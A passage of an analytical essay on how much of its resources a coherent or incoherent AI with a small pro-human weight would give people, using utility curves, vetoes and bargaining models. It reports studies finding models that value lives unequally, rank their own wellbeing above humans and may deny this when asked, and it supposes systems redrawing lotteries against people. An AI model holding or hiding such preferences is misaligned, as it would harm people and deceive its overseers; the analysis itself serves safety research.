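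Whether to call this system coherent depends on what counts as an outcome. It breaks the usual rules of expected utility theory if outcomes include only who gets what, but it may satisfy them if outcomes also include the chances people had. Bradley and Stefánsson don't settle which description of outcomes is better.

The system would also have to act on the result of the draw. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) describes someone who prefers tossing a coin between X and Y to having either for certain. Once the coin has landed, this person would apparently rather toss it again. If they also prefer X to Y, they will never accept Y. A system that prefers its other aims could likewise redraw whenever the result favoured people, until it got a result that favoured those other aims.

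Dekel and colleagues report a reply from the economist Mark Machina, who argues that a person's preferences after the toss should take account of the risk they have already borne, in which case they will still want to do what they planned. Bradley and Stefánsson call an agent resolute if it sticks to its original plan, and sophisticated if it predicts what it will want later and plans around that. A sophisticated agent that expected to ignore a result in people's favour wouldn't hold the draw. Bradley and Stefánsson write that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication, but they argue that even a sophisticated agent can keep to a lottery if it cares about chances in the right way, for example by respecting the result because both sides had their chance before the draw.

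Diamond's coin toss makes sense because Robbie and Bobbie can't share the good. Electricity and computing time are easy to divide, so a coherent system that wanted people to have something could give them a small share every time instead of a small chance of getting it all.

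## What one coherent utility function gives a small weight

A system that never chooses at random and applies the same utility function to every decision could still give people almost any share of its resources. For example, three systems might each divide 1,000 megawatt-hours a day between a town and a data centre. One gives the town nothing, another gives it 10 megawatt-hours, and the third gives it 500. All three are consistent if each divides the power the same way every day.

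Economists can test this kind of consistency from purchases alone. If a buyer chooses basket X when basket Y costs less, and chooses Y when X costs less, no utility function that counts more as better can explain both purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such pairs and longer chains like them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite record of purchases fits a utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests using GARP to train models as well as to test them. Such training would remove contradictions without pushing a model toward any particular share of spending on people, because a buyer that always spends nothing on people satisfies GARP, as does one that always spends half.

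### How diminishing returns divide a budget

Let xᵢ be the amount a system spends on value i, and let wᵢ be that value's weight. A common way to write a utility function with diminishing returns is

U = Σᵢ wᵢ × xᵢ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The higher the exponent γ, the faster returns diminish. If γ is 0, utility is linear, so the millionth unit spent on a value adds as much as the first. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm, wᵢ ln xᵢ, is used instead.

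A little more spending on value i adds utility at the rate wᵢ × xᵢ^(−γ). If this rate were higher for people than for the system's other aims, the system would gain by moving resources to people, and it would go on moving them until the two rates were equal:

w_people × x_people^(−γ) = w_other × x_other^(−γ)

x_people / x_other = (w_people / w_other)^(1/γ)

So spending on each value is proportional to w^(1/γ). The table shows what this gives for weights of 1 and 99 percent.

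| γ | People's resources : everything else | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 (linear) | approaching 0 : 1 | approaching nothing |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1 : 9,801 | 0.01% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 : 9.95 | 9% |

With linear utility, a unit of resources always adds 0.01 to utility if it goes to people and 0.99 if it goes elsewhere, so every unit goes elsewhere. When utility is only nearly linear, people still get almost nothing, about one part in 10²⁰ of the resources at γ = 0.1.

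At γ = 0.5, quadrupling the spending on a value doubles what it contributes. Returns on the other aims diminish so slowly that the system spends 9,801 times as much on them as on people. Making a random chooser twice as reliable also squares the odds and gives the same number, but this system gives people their 0.01 percent every time.

A system divides its resources in proportion to the weights of its values only if its utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of the spending on a value adds the same amount of utility. A value with a weight of 1 percent then gets exactly 1 percent of the resources. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same share if people's side has 1 percent of the bargaining power.

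At γ = 2, utility is −w/x, so each halving of people's resources doubles the shortfall. Neglecting any value soon reduces total utility greatly, so people get a share of resources about nine times their weight. As γ rises further, the weights matter less and the split approaches half each.

All of these systems are fully coherent. Making a system more coherent could move it to any row of the table, because γ is part of what the system values and coherence doesn't require any particular γ.

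The table also treats everything else as a single aim. If the other 99 percent were split among 99 aims with a weight of 1 percent each, all the weights would be equal and people would get 1 percent of the resources at any γ above 0. Compared with what they would get against one large aim, that is about a hundred times as much at γ = 0.5 and about a ninth as much at γ = 2. People get the same share in both cases only if utility is logarithmic (γ = 1).

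Except in the logarithmic case, people's share also depends on how many resources it takes to help them. If helping them took a thousandth of the resources, their share at γ = 0.5 would rise from 0.01 percent to 9 percent, because each unit of resources would do much more good. At γ = 2 their share would fall from 9 percent to 0.3 percent, because they would need much less.

### When the budget grows

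If every value has the same γ, the shares stay fixed however rich the system becomes. They can shift enormously if returns diminish faster for some values than for others. Let one unit be everything the system controls today, and let its utility be logarithmic in what it spends on people (x) and linear in what it spends on its other aims (y):

U = 0.01 × ln x + 0.99 × y

The system spends 0.0101 units on people, or about 1 percent of what it has. If its resources grow a millionfold, it still spends 0.0101 units, or about one part in 100 million. People would be as well off as before, but anyone who expected them to keep their 1 percent would have overestimated the spending on them by a factor of a million.

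Swapping the two functions reverses the result:

U = 0.01 × x + 0.99 × ln y

Now the system spends its first 99 units on its other aims and everything after that on people. An observer today would see people get nothing, but people would get 901 units once the system had 1,000. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this low-weight case from that of an AI with only some human values.

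### Demands that can be fully met

The formula assumes that people could always use more. Some demands have a limit, though, and a limited demand can do well even against linear aims. Suppose that keeping everyone alive and well costs a billionth of all the system's resources and adds 0.01 units of utility, and that spending more on people adds nothing. Everything else adds 0.99 units in proportion to the resources it gets. The system has two sensible options:

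- Spend nothing on people: 0.99
- Meet the demand in full: 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.999999999

Meeting the demand adds ten million times as much utility as it takes away, so even a system with linear aims meets it. It would still do so if that took 1 percent of everything it had, or if the weight on people fell to roughly a billionth. A billionth is not absurdly low for a system on an astronomical scale, since Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light.

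In this example, people get a billionth of the resources, which is enough to satisfy the value completely. Raising its weight from 1 percent to 50 percent wouldn't get them any more, because more resources wouldn't satisfy it any further. The result is therefore neither a share proportional to the weight nor compression to zero.

The result changes completely if the pro-human value is linear too. Let each extra unit of resources do people as much good as the last, perhaps because the system wants as much human flourishing as possible and could always create more people. Then

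U = 0.01 × x + 0.99 × (1 − x) = 0.99 − 0.98 × x

where x is now the fraction spent on people. Any spending on them lowers the total, so they get nothing. Even with a weight of 49 percent they would still get nothing. The more ambitious concern for people leaves them worse off, because it competes with the other aims for every unit and loses each time.

A system could have both kinds of concern. If half of the 0.01 came from keeping existing people alive and well, and the other half grew with resources without limit, the system would meet the limited demand and devote no further resources to the pro-human value. So whether the people alive today survive depends less on the size of the weight than on whether part of the value can be fully satisfied with few resources.

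The outcome also depends on what satisfies the value. If preserving a small population added the same 0.01 units with a thousandth of the resources, the system would do that instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also object to treating the demands as independent. They say that people who want to preserve nature also dislike suffering, so a more powerful humanity would probably edit nature, for example by anaesthetising animals that larvae are eating alive. The sums above leave this out because they treat the 0.01 units from people as independent of the system's other preferences. If an AI's values interact, it might use the billionth for people whom it has changed to suit those preferences.

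### Why a measured weight may not carry over

Researchers measure weights over the outcomes they happen to test. Imagine an experiment in which each option helps between 0 and 1,000 people and gives an AI between 0 and 1,000 computer chips. The researcher scores the worst result for each as 0 and the best as 1, and finds weights of 0.01 for people and 0.99 for chips. Helping one person is then worth 0.00001, and one chip is worth 0.00099.

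If the options had offered up to 100,000 chips, and the model valued each chip equally, the full range of chips would have been worth 99 on the same scale. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would then reduce people's weight from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. The model would make the same choices in both experiments.

A successor's options may cover a range that no experiment could include, and whether it keeps supporting people can depend on why the range has grown. If the system simply has more resources, keeping the same number of people alive still takes the same amount away from its other aims. That amount is a smaller fraction of the total, but the decision doesn't change. If the system learns to get far more out of each unit of resources, every unit it uses to support people becomes a bigger sacrifice. In the example with the billionth, the system stops supporting people once a unit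 of resources does more than about ten million times as much for its other aims. Better technology might also let it look after people with fewer resources, and if both kinds of efficiency improved by the same factor, the system would keep supporting them.

Yamin and colleagues estimated weights for four kinds of diagnosis, from heart disease to the causes of an infant's crying, and describe the results as tradeoffs specific to each task. The weight a model gives a missed heart condition relative to a false alarm is not meant to predict how it would weigh a missed fever, let alone human survival.

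### Choices that cannot be divided

Diminishing returns protect a small value only when the system can give it a small amount. Some decisions allow no division, such as whether to dismantle Earth for its materials. Then the system adds up the weighted gains for each option and picks the higher total. With weights of 1 and 99 percent, the option that is better for people wins only if

0.01 × (people's gain) > 0.99 × (the other aims' loss)

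People win a conflict only when the other aims would lose less than a ninety-ninth of what people would gain. If every gain and loss between 0 and 1 is equally likely, people win one conflict in 198. If people's gain is always the largest possible, they win about one in 99, which would reproduce the 1 percent of the running example without any randomness. In every conflict people won, the two options would be almost equally good for the other aims.

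One decision might settle everything. In that case, the system would spare people only if doing so meant giving up little enough of what else it values. The outcome would be certain either way, whereas a system that drew a ranking at random would give people a 1 percent chance. An observer who didn't know how much the system would have to give up might reasonably say that people had a 1 percent chance, but that number would reflect the observer's uncertainty, and running the same decision again would give the same result.

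A more capable system may also turn an indivisible choice into a divisible one. A system that can build its machines only on Earth has to choose between the machines and the people. If it can build them on Mercury instead, it can leave Earth alone and accept a small loss.

### Exchange rates between lives

The evidence that looks most like a measurement of γ comes from the exchange-rate experiment by Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models to compare outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a certain country or years of healthy life for a certain person. After estimating a utility for each outcome, they fitted a curve for each good:

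U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

The curve often fitted very closely. The researchers excluded from the results any good whose fit had a mean squared error above 0.05. They then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another.

At these rates, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The model may deny these preferences when asked directly.

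Taking the curves literally and adding them together would strongly support the proportional answer, but the experiment doesn't justify adding them. The sum would correspond to γ = 1, and b would drop out of the calculation. Spending on each good would then be proportional to its a, so if people's a were 1 percent of the total, people would get 1 percent of the resources.

Every question offered a quantity of one good against a quantity of another, and never a package of both. The same answers therefore fit very different ways of valuing packages. Let J be the number of Japanese lives and A the number of American lives that a system saves, and let one Japanese life count as much as ten American ones when a question offers only one kind. Both of these functions agree with that, apart from a constant in the scale:

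- Sum of logarithms: U = ln J + ln 10 + ln A
- Logarithm of a sum: U = ln(10 × J + A)

If saving a life costs the same in both countries, a system with the sum of logarithms divides its budget equally, even though its exchange rate is ten to one. A system with the logarithm of a sum spends everything on Japanese lives. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test which of these functions, if either, describes GPT-4o. The sum of logarithms also has a technical problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An outcome that mentioned only Japanese lives would be infinitely bad unless the system assumed some American lives were saved too.

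Exchange rates can depend on the amounts, which a single figure such as "ten to one" doesn't show. If a is twice as large for one good as for another and b is the same for both, one unit of the first is worth one unit of the second, but ten units of the first are worth a hundred of the second.

The logarithm is also uncertain. A model may easily tell one life from two but treat 500 and 501 almost alike, just as people judge large quantities by their ratio. Because the utilities are inferred from how reliably a model chooses the larger amount, this alone could flatten the curve, even if the model valued every life equally. The lottery experiments count somewhat against this explanation, since larger models valued gambles at close to the average utility of their outcomes. Even a small error in γ would change people's share, which would be 0.6 percent at γ = 0.9 and 1.5 percent at γ = 1.1. A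 logarithm that fits thousands of lives also may not fit the resources of a solar system.

The wording of the question may also have affected the rates. It described the options as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. News that someone survived a flood also implies that there was a flood. A model could rank such news differently from how it would rank the lives if it had to choose whom to save.

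### Later measurements of the rates

The rates vary greatly between newer models. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous Arctotherium, applied a similar method to models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but put white people's lives at about a twentieth of the value of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had clear differences among all the groups, and Grok 4 Fast had hardly any. The rates of GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano differed from those of GPT-5, so one model's rates were a poor guide to another's even within the same developer and generation. This method has the same limits as the original. A model with equal exchange rates could still divide a budget unequally.

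Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the utility experiment with five models and 50 outcomes and varied the task. The models answered either a bare question or one that arose while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another, and 3.68 times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exchange rate between money and human lives shifted by a factor of 1.89.

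Some of this spread probably comes from chance, because the researchers divided the largest of five estimates by the smallest. Two tasks typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, which may explain why a few changed more than thirtyfold.

One of the reversals concerns human survival. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

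Diminishing returns can magnify or shrink errors like these. If an observer's estimate of people's weight relative to everything else is wrong by a factor of 2.47, the predicted division of resources is wrong by the same factor at γ = 1. The error grows to a factor of 6.1 at γ = 0.5 and shrinks to a factor of 1.6 at γ = 2.

### How models divide budgets

Asking a model to divide a budget avoids the problem of single goods. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how four commercial models, from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok families, divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve spending areas. All four gave pensions far less than the two countries do, and gave housing and employment noticeably more. The study suggests that the models' choices reflect what people talk about rather than what governments spend. It found that the models differed mainly in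 how evenly they spread the money.

A system maximising a linear utility would put the whole budget into one area, unless some areas could absorb only a limited amount. So spreading the money out is some evidence of diminishing returns, but it may just reflect how governments normally budget. The models were also advising on how to spend other people's money, with none of their own aims at stake.

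A researcher couldn't infer γ from seeing an AI divide a real budget between people and its other aims only once. Giving people 1 percent of the budget fits a weight of 1 percent at γ = 1, 9 percent at γ = 0.5, or 0.01 percent at γ = 2. The researcher could distinguish these cases by changing the price. When the cost of helping people doubles, spending on them stays the same at γ = 1, falls by about half at γ = 0.5, and rises by about 41 percent at γ = 2. The answers might still depend on how the researcher asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the results of tests of this general kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

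*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* is also relevant if effort counts as a resource. Models wrote entries for a competition where a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won, and they didn't reliably do better work for outcomes they ranked higher.

### What responses to risk reveal

Another way to estimate γ is to measure a coherent system's attitude to risk, because the same utility curve determines how it values gambles and how it divides a budget. A system that will give up more for certainty will also divide a budget more evenly. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of getting 1 unit of something and a 50 percent chance of getting 100. With linear utility, it would value the gamble as highly as a certain 50.5 units. At γ = 0.5, it would value the gamble as highly as about 30 certain units, at γ = 1 as highly as 10, and at γ = 2 as highly as about 2.

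In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Every model was risk-averse, though to different degrees, which is evidence against linear utility, at least for money. However, their measure of risk aversion doesn't convert directly into γ, and a model could be cautious with investments and still value each additional life equally.

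The models ranked options fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences varied. Adding a third investment that was worse in every respect could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, and so could reordering the list. These changes affected the model's choice only when the options were nearly tied, so an irrelevant option could change a choice that a small pro-human value would otherwise have determined.

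Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to adopt chosen attitudes to risk, and its later choices closely matched the targets. Developers who wanted a model to take more risk when investing might therefore lower γ without intending to change how the model treats people. In a system with one utility function for everything, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 would cut people's share from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, even though their weight stayed the same.

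Present models may not have one utility function that covers every situation. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, told models to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities. They then estimated how much weight each character gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They made separate estimates from 15 standard tests from behavioural economics and from three games in which players' interests conflict, such as sharing a resource that can run out. The weights from the standard tests didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, although estimates from one game helped to predict play in the others.

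A player may take too much from a shared resource because it cares little about others, or because it plans only one round ahead. Abels and colleagues allow for this by estimating the weights together with habits such as planning only a short way ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. If a system gives people 1 percent because it plans badly, better planning could raise or lower people's share without any change in its weights or in γ.

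## Parts with vetoes: incomplete preferences and bargaining

A system may also lack a single utility function because its preferences are incomplete. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described how such a system could protect a minor value completely. His example, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), is an agent that likes pepperoni and mushrooms on its pizza and likes having both best. If it has only one of them, it won't swap it for the other. It has a preferential gap between the two rather than being indifferent. Nobody can take its money through a cycle of trades, because it refuses the first swap.

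This agent behaves like a committee of two members who must both approve any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each blocks the swap that would remove their topping, but both approve adding the second topping. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite set of options. Each member scores every option, and the system switches options only if no member's score falls.

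If one member favours human welfare and the other favours everything else, the pro-human member can protect human welfare with its veto, whatever its weight. The system can't take a town's water for a data centre, however much its other aims would gain. This is the strongest formal version of the claim that incoherence protects minor values. The system is incoherent only in that it has no single standard that ranks every pair of options.

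The veto protects only what people already have, because the other member can block any improvement for people that sets back the other aims. Suppose the system faces 100 conflicts, and the existing arrangement favours people in one and the other aims in 99. The committee leaves all 100 as they are. The two members have equal power, but people's share of choices is 1 percent, which reflects only the starting arrangement.

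Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Every trader can refuse a trade but cares only about their own holdings, and traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth. If a pro-human value were like a trader with 1 percent of the wealth, it would have close to the proportional share and would keep it as long as it traded about as well as the others.

### Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses

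Many writers on AI safety have argued that a capable system would have to complete its preferences, because it would otherwise lose things it values. The usual argument is a money pump. Suppose the person from earlier, who was torn between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, has the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between these and the album, so she may swap them for the album. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she may then swap the album for the egg. She now has the egg without the dollar, which she considers worse than what she started with.

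Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses arguments like this to defend completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley replies that her preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. He proposes the rule of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

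Thornley shows that following this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up an option only if it can later choose one that is no worse.

He also checked the theorems that people cite for the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they concern beliefs. They show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete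 and transitive preferences.

A critic in the comments offered a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every switch between two states of the world, and no series of switches can drain its money, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The critic acknowledged that pricing every switch presupposes complete preferences. Neither had a theorem showing that an agent must give up its preferential gaps, so this part of the dispute doesn't rule out the pro-human veto. Wentworth's committee would avoid the pump even without Thornley's rule, because one member would block the swap of the egg for the album.

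### How strong the pressure is

Grace treats coherence as a force that can act in three ways, because theorems alone don't change anyone's preferences. An agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant wants its user to have both money and a better membership, so it has a reason to change how it trades them off.

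Whether an agent acts on such a reason is less clear. AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to reform without outside intervention: it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, it treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and it can alter its preferences. The third condition can fail even in a very intelligent agent. Someone who pays to go round a preference cycle has bought a series of swaps, each of which they considered an improvement, so by their own preferences they could conclude that the money was well spent. Grace doubts that a truly incoherent creature must want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that such creatures often would in practice.

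A committee with vetoes has even less reason to reform because of losses, since its choices don't cycle, but it does miss opportunities. In Grace's example of a deadlocked couple in a parked car, the two could go to the mountain today and the sea tomorrow, and both might prefer that to spending another weekend in the driveway.

### What the parts can gain from a contract

Soares eventually changed Wentworth's mind by persuading him that traders with vetoes miss opportunities they could take by making contracts. Soares wrote up a conversation between them as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the argument with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John therefore blocks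 any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, John could promise to allow the first change if David promises to allow the second. They would then sometimes go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is likely to come up more often than the other, they can draw lots to decide whether each promise takes effect, setting the odds so that they have anchovy exactly as often as before. The only overall change is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both.

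The same trick is available whenever a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the system has an incentive to fill in its missing preferences until a single utility function describes its choices. Their argument is intuitive, not a rigorous proof. It assumes that the members expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AIs that people can shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell think their argument counts against that proposal.

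The two positions are compatible. Thornley's rule prevents an agent from ending up worse off, by its own preferences, than it could have been, while the contract gives members with vetoes a benefit they would otherwise miss.

Suppose a system can build a dam and a hospital, and one part of it favours people while the main part favours everything else. Two trades show what a contract could mean for the weak pro-human value.

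| | Main part | Pro-human part |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | +10 | −1 |
| Hospital | −5 | +5 |
| Both | +5 | +4 |

With vetoes, the pro-human part blocks the dam and the main part blocks the hospital, so neither gets built. Both parts would gain if the system built both. A single utility function can approve each project separately if its pro-human weight w satisfies two conditions:

Dam: 10 × (1 − w) − w > 0, so w < 10/11

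Hospital: 5 × w − 5 × (1 − w) > 0, so w > 1/2

With any weight between 1/2 and 10/11, the system can complete its preferences and leave people better off than they were under the deadlock. A weight of 1 percent would lead it to build only the dam, which would leave people worse off than the deadlock did, so the pro-human part would veto that weight.

The size of a weight depends on the units, so a weight above one half doesn't mean the minor value has taken over. If we measured the pro-human part's utility in units one ninety-ninth as large, the dam would subtract 99 and the hospital would add 495. Both projects would then be approved at any weight between 1 percent and about 9 percent.

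The committee could also vote on the dam and the hospital as a package. It could then gain from the deal without deciding whether the dam alone was better than nothing, so its preferences could stay incomplete. But with many projects available, it would have to follow something like a single exchange rate to avoid waste. Suppose it builds the hospital, which takes 5 from the main part and gives people 5, but turns down clinics that would each take 2 and give people 3. Replacing the hospital with two clinics would be better for both parts. Such improvements run out only when the committee accepts every project that does people enough good for what it takes from the main part and rejects the rest, as it would if it gave people's good a fixed weight.

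The argument for a contract doesn't determine the exchange rate. Suppose the system always builds the dam but builds the hospital only with probability q. The main part then gains 10 − 5q on average and the pro-human part gains 5q − 1. Both gain at any q above 1/5, but the pro-human part gains only 0.05 at q = 0.21, compared with 4 at q = 1. Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice of q as a bargaining problem.

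The pro-human part could also do worse than it expected. If the draw went against the hospital, people would lose 1 and get nothing in return. A part that still had its veto would then block the dam, so the contract works only if it is binding. And if the pro-human part expected many hospitals but the system had mostly dams to build, the contract could leave people worse off than the vetoes would have.

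### Rules for dividing the gains

Economists have two classic answers to how a group should combine its members' interests. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed that each person's preferences, and those of society as a whole, satisfy the conditions for expected utility. If society is also indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, its utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. According to Harsanyi, whether they have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much we know about the individuals.

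A committee that completed its preferences in this way would have a single utility function, so if its parts' utilities were linear, a pro-human weight of 1 percent would again get people nothing from a divisible budget.

John Nash gave the other answer in 1950. A party's gain from an agreement is how much better it does than its fallback, which is what it would get if the parties failed to agree. The solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. This version treats the parties as equals, but a later one raises each party's gain to the power of its bargaining weight before multiplying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the weighted version to someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargainers, and each theory's weight is the probability the person assigns to it.

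For a pro-human part with a bargaining weight of 1 percent, let x be the fraction of the budget that goes to people, and let d_people and d_other be the fractions that each side would get without an agreement. The solution maximises

(x − d_people)^0.01 × (1 − x − d_other)^0.99

which gives

x = d_people + 0.01 × (1 − d_people − d_other)

If both fallbacks are zero, people get exactly 1 percent. Taking the logarithm of the product shows why:

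0.01 × ln x + 0.99 × ln(1 − x)

A system with logarithmic utility maximises the same sum, but here each part's utility is linear, so bargaining can produce a proportional share without diminishing returns. Other fallbacks give very different shares.

| What happens if the parts don't agree | People's share with a bargaining weight of 1% |
|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 1% |
| A draw gives one side everything, with a 1% chance for people | 1% |
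| People keep 5% and the rest goes to waste | 5.95% |
| The main part keeps 99.9% and the rest goes to waste | 0.001% |
| The main part keeps everything | Nothing |

A part's fallback can matter more than its bargaining weight. In the committee with vetoes, the fallback is whatever people have now, so a pro-human part with a good starting position does well even if its weight is tiny. If both fallbacks were zero and the two parts bargained as equals, people would get half the budget. An observer would therefore need to know both the fallbacks and the bargaining weights, and couldn't infer either from a 1 percent share of choices.

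Nash's solution has the advantage that changing the units of a part's utility doesn't affect the outcome. In the example with the dam and the hospital, a 1 percent bargaining weight gives q = 0.218 in any units. In the original units, the pro-human part gains 0.09 and the main part gains 8.91.

A minor part can also do better than its weight if a good compromise exists. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options. The first is worth 1 to one theory and 0 to the other, the second is a compromise worth 0.7 to both, and the third is the reverse of the first. The bargaining solution is the compromise as long as each theory has a weight of at least 30 percent. If a pro-human part had a weight of 1 percent, the solution would be to choose the compromise with a probability of 1 in 30 and the main part's favourite otherwise. People would then get 2.3 percent of their best possible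 outcome, while the main part would get 99 percent of its own.

### One bargain or many

Bargaining also differs from giving each part its own budget. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) starts from the idea that someone who is unsure between moral theories should divide their donations in proportion to how likely they think each theory is. It then describes a case where this goes badly. Jane is equally torn between a theory on which more people should be born and one on which fewer should. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out. Under both theories, it would have been better to buy bed nets to protect children from malaria, although this isn't the best use of the money under either.

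A system could waste a pro-human budget in the same way, by spending 99 percent of its resources on factories that poison rivers and 1 percent on cleaning the rivers. People might gain more if it spent the 1 percent on moving the factories instead.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also find it plausible that someone facing a series of choices should give priority in each one to the theories with the most at stake in it, relative to their stakes in the other choices. This could greatly help a minor value. Suppose a system faces 100 decisions that matter equally to its other aims. One concerns human survival and accounts for 90 percent of what the pro-human part could gain, and the other 99 share the remaining 10 percent.

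If the parts bargain over each decision separately, and each part's fallback is its worst outcome, people would have a 1 percent chance of winning each decision, including the one about whether they survive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two options and this fallback, Nash's solution is the same as drawing a theory at random and following it.

If the parts instead bargain over all 100 decisions at once, the best agreement gives the pro-human part the decision about survival for certain and gives the main part the other 99. The pro-human part still wins one decision in 100, but it gets 90 percent of everything it could have gained. Under a weighted sum, it wins no decisions. If each part's total possible gain counts as 1 and the pro-human part's weight is 0.01, sparing people adds 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to the sum and takes away 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The pro-human part narrowly loses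 that decision and loses all the others by much more.

The single large bargain is less favorable to people if survival also matters a great deal to the main part. If the decision about survival accounted for half of what the other aims could gain, people would have only a 2 percent chance of winning it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognise that this dependence on how many decisions the bargain covers is a problem for their approach. They tentatively prefer one version of the more common method, which adds up an option's choiceworthiness under each theory, weighted by the theory's probability. But they are asking how a person should decide under moral uncertainty, so their reasons for preferring a weighted sum don't establish which method, if either, describes a trained network.

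### Whether parts of a network can bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining between moral theories "only metaphorical", and say there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They can therefore choose whichever fallback leads to the most sensible advice. Someone predicting what an AI will do has to find the fallback its network actually has, and if there is none, the formula gives no answer.

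Wentworth treats the existence of subagents in trained networks as an open empirical question. His result is that a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, so finding preferences that fit a committee wouldn't show that the network contains separate parts. His argument covers only systems that choose without randomness, which excludes most language models as people normally run them.

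A commenter on *Why Subagents?* pointed out that the result depends mostly on requiring unanimity, and Wentworth agreed. In one of the commenter's variations, either member can retaliate by removing the other's topping, and a pizza with only one topping ends up as plain cheese. If only the member who wants mushrooms can retaliate, the committee's preferences become complete and mushroom ranks above pepperoni. A pro-human disposition that could be outvoted, or that couldn't block changes, would get no protection from being one part among many.

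The way a language model produces text looks more like a weighted sum than a committee with vetoes. Roughly, the network scores each possible next word by adding up contributions from many components. One component can lower the score of an answer that would harm people, but others can raise it by more. The model also has to give some answer, and a question that offers only "A" or "B" has no status quo for it to keep. Wentworth accepts that his committee model can't be used to predict which pizza an agent would pick if it had neither and had to choose. The result would depend on the agent's internal structure.

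Refusals come closer to a veto, since they generally held in Tim's tests even when a request appealed to values the model ranked highly. A refusal also provides a fallback, because it leaves things more or less as they were. A system that refused to take part in anything that would kill people could spare them even if it hardly ever acted for their benefit otherwise.

A researcher could test a model for vetoes by varying the starting arrangement. They might tell the model that a town has the use of a river and ask whether to transfer it to a data centre, then reverse the two roles in a separate conversation. A model with a preferential gap would reject both transfers, and would still reject them if either were made slightly more attractive. The researcher would also need to run the test on trivial subjects, because the model may have learned from human writing to leave things as they are,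 whatever the subject.

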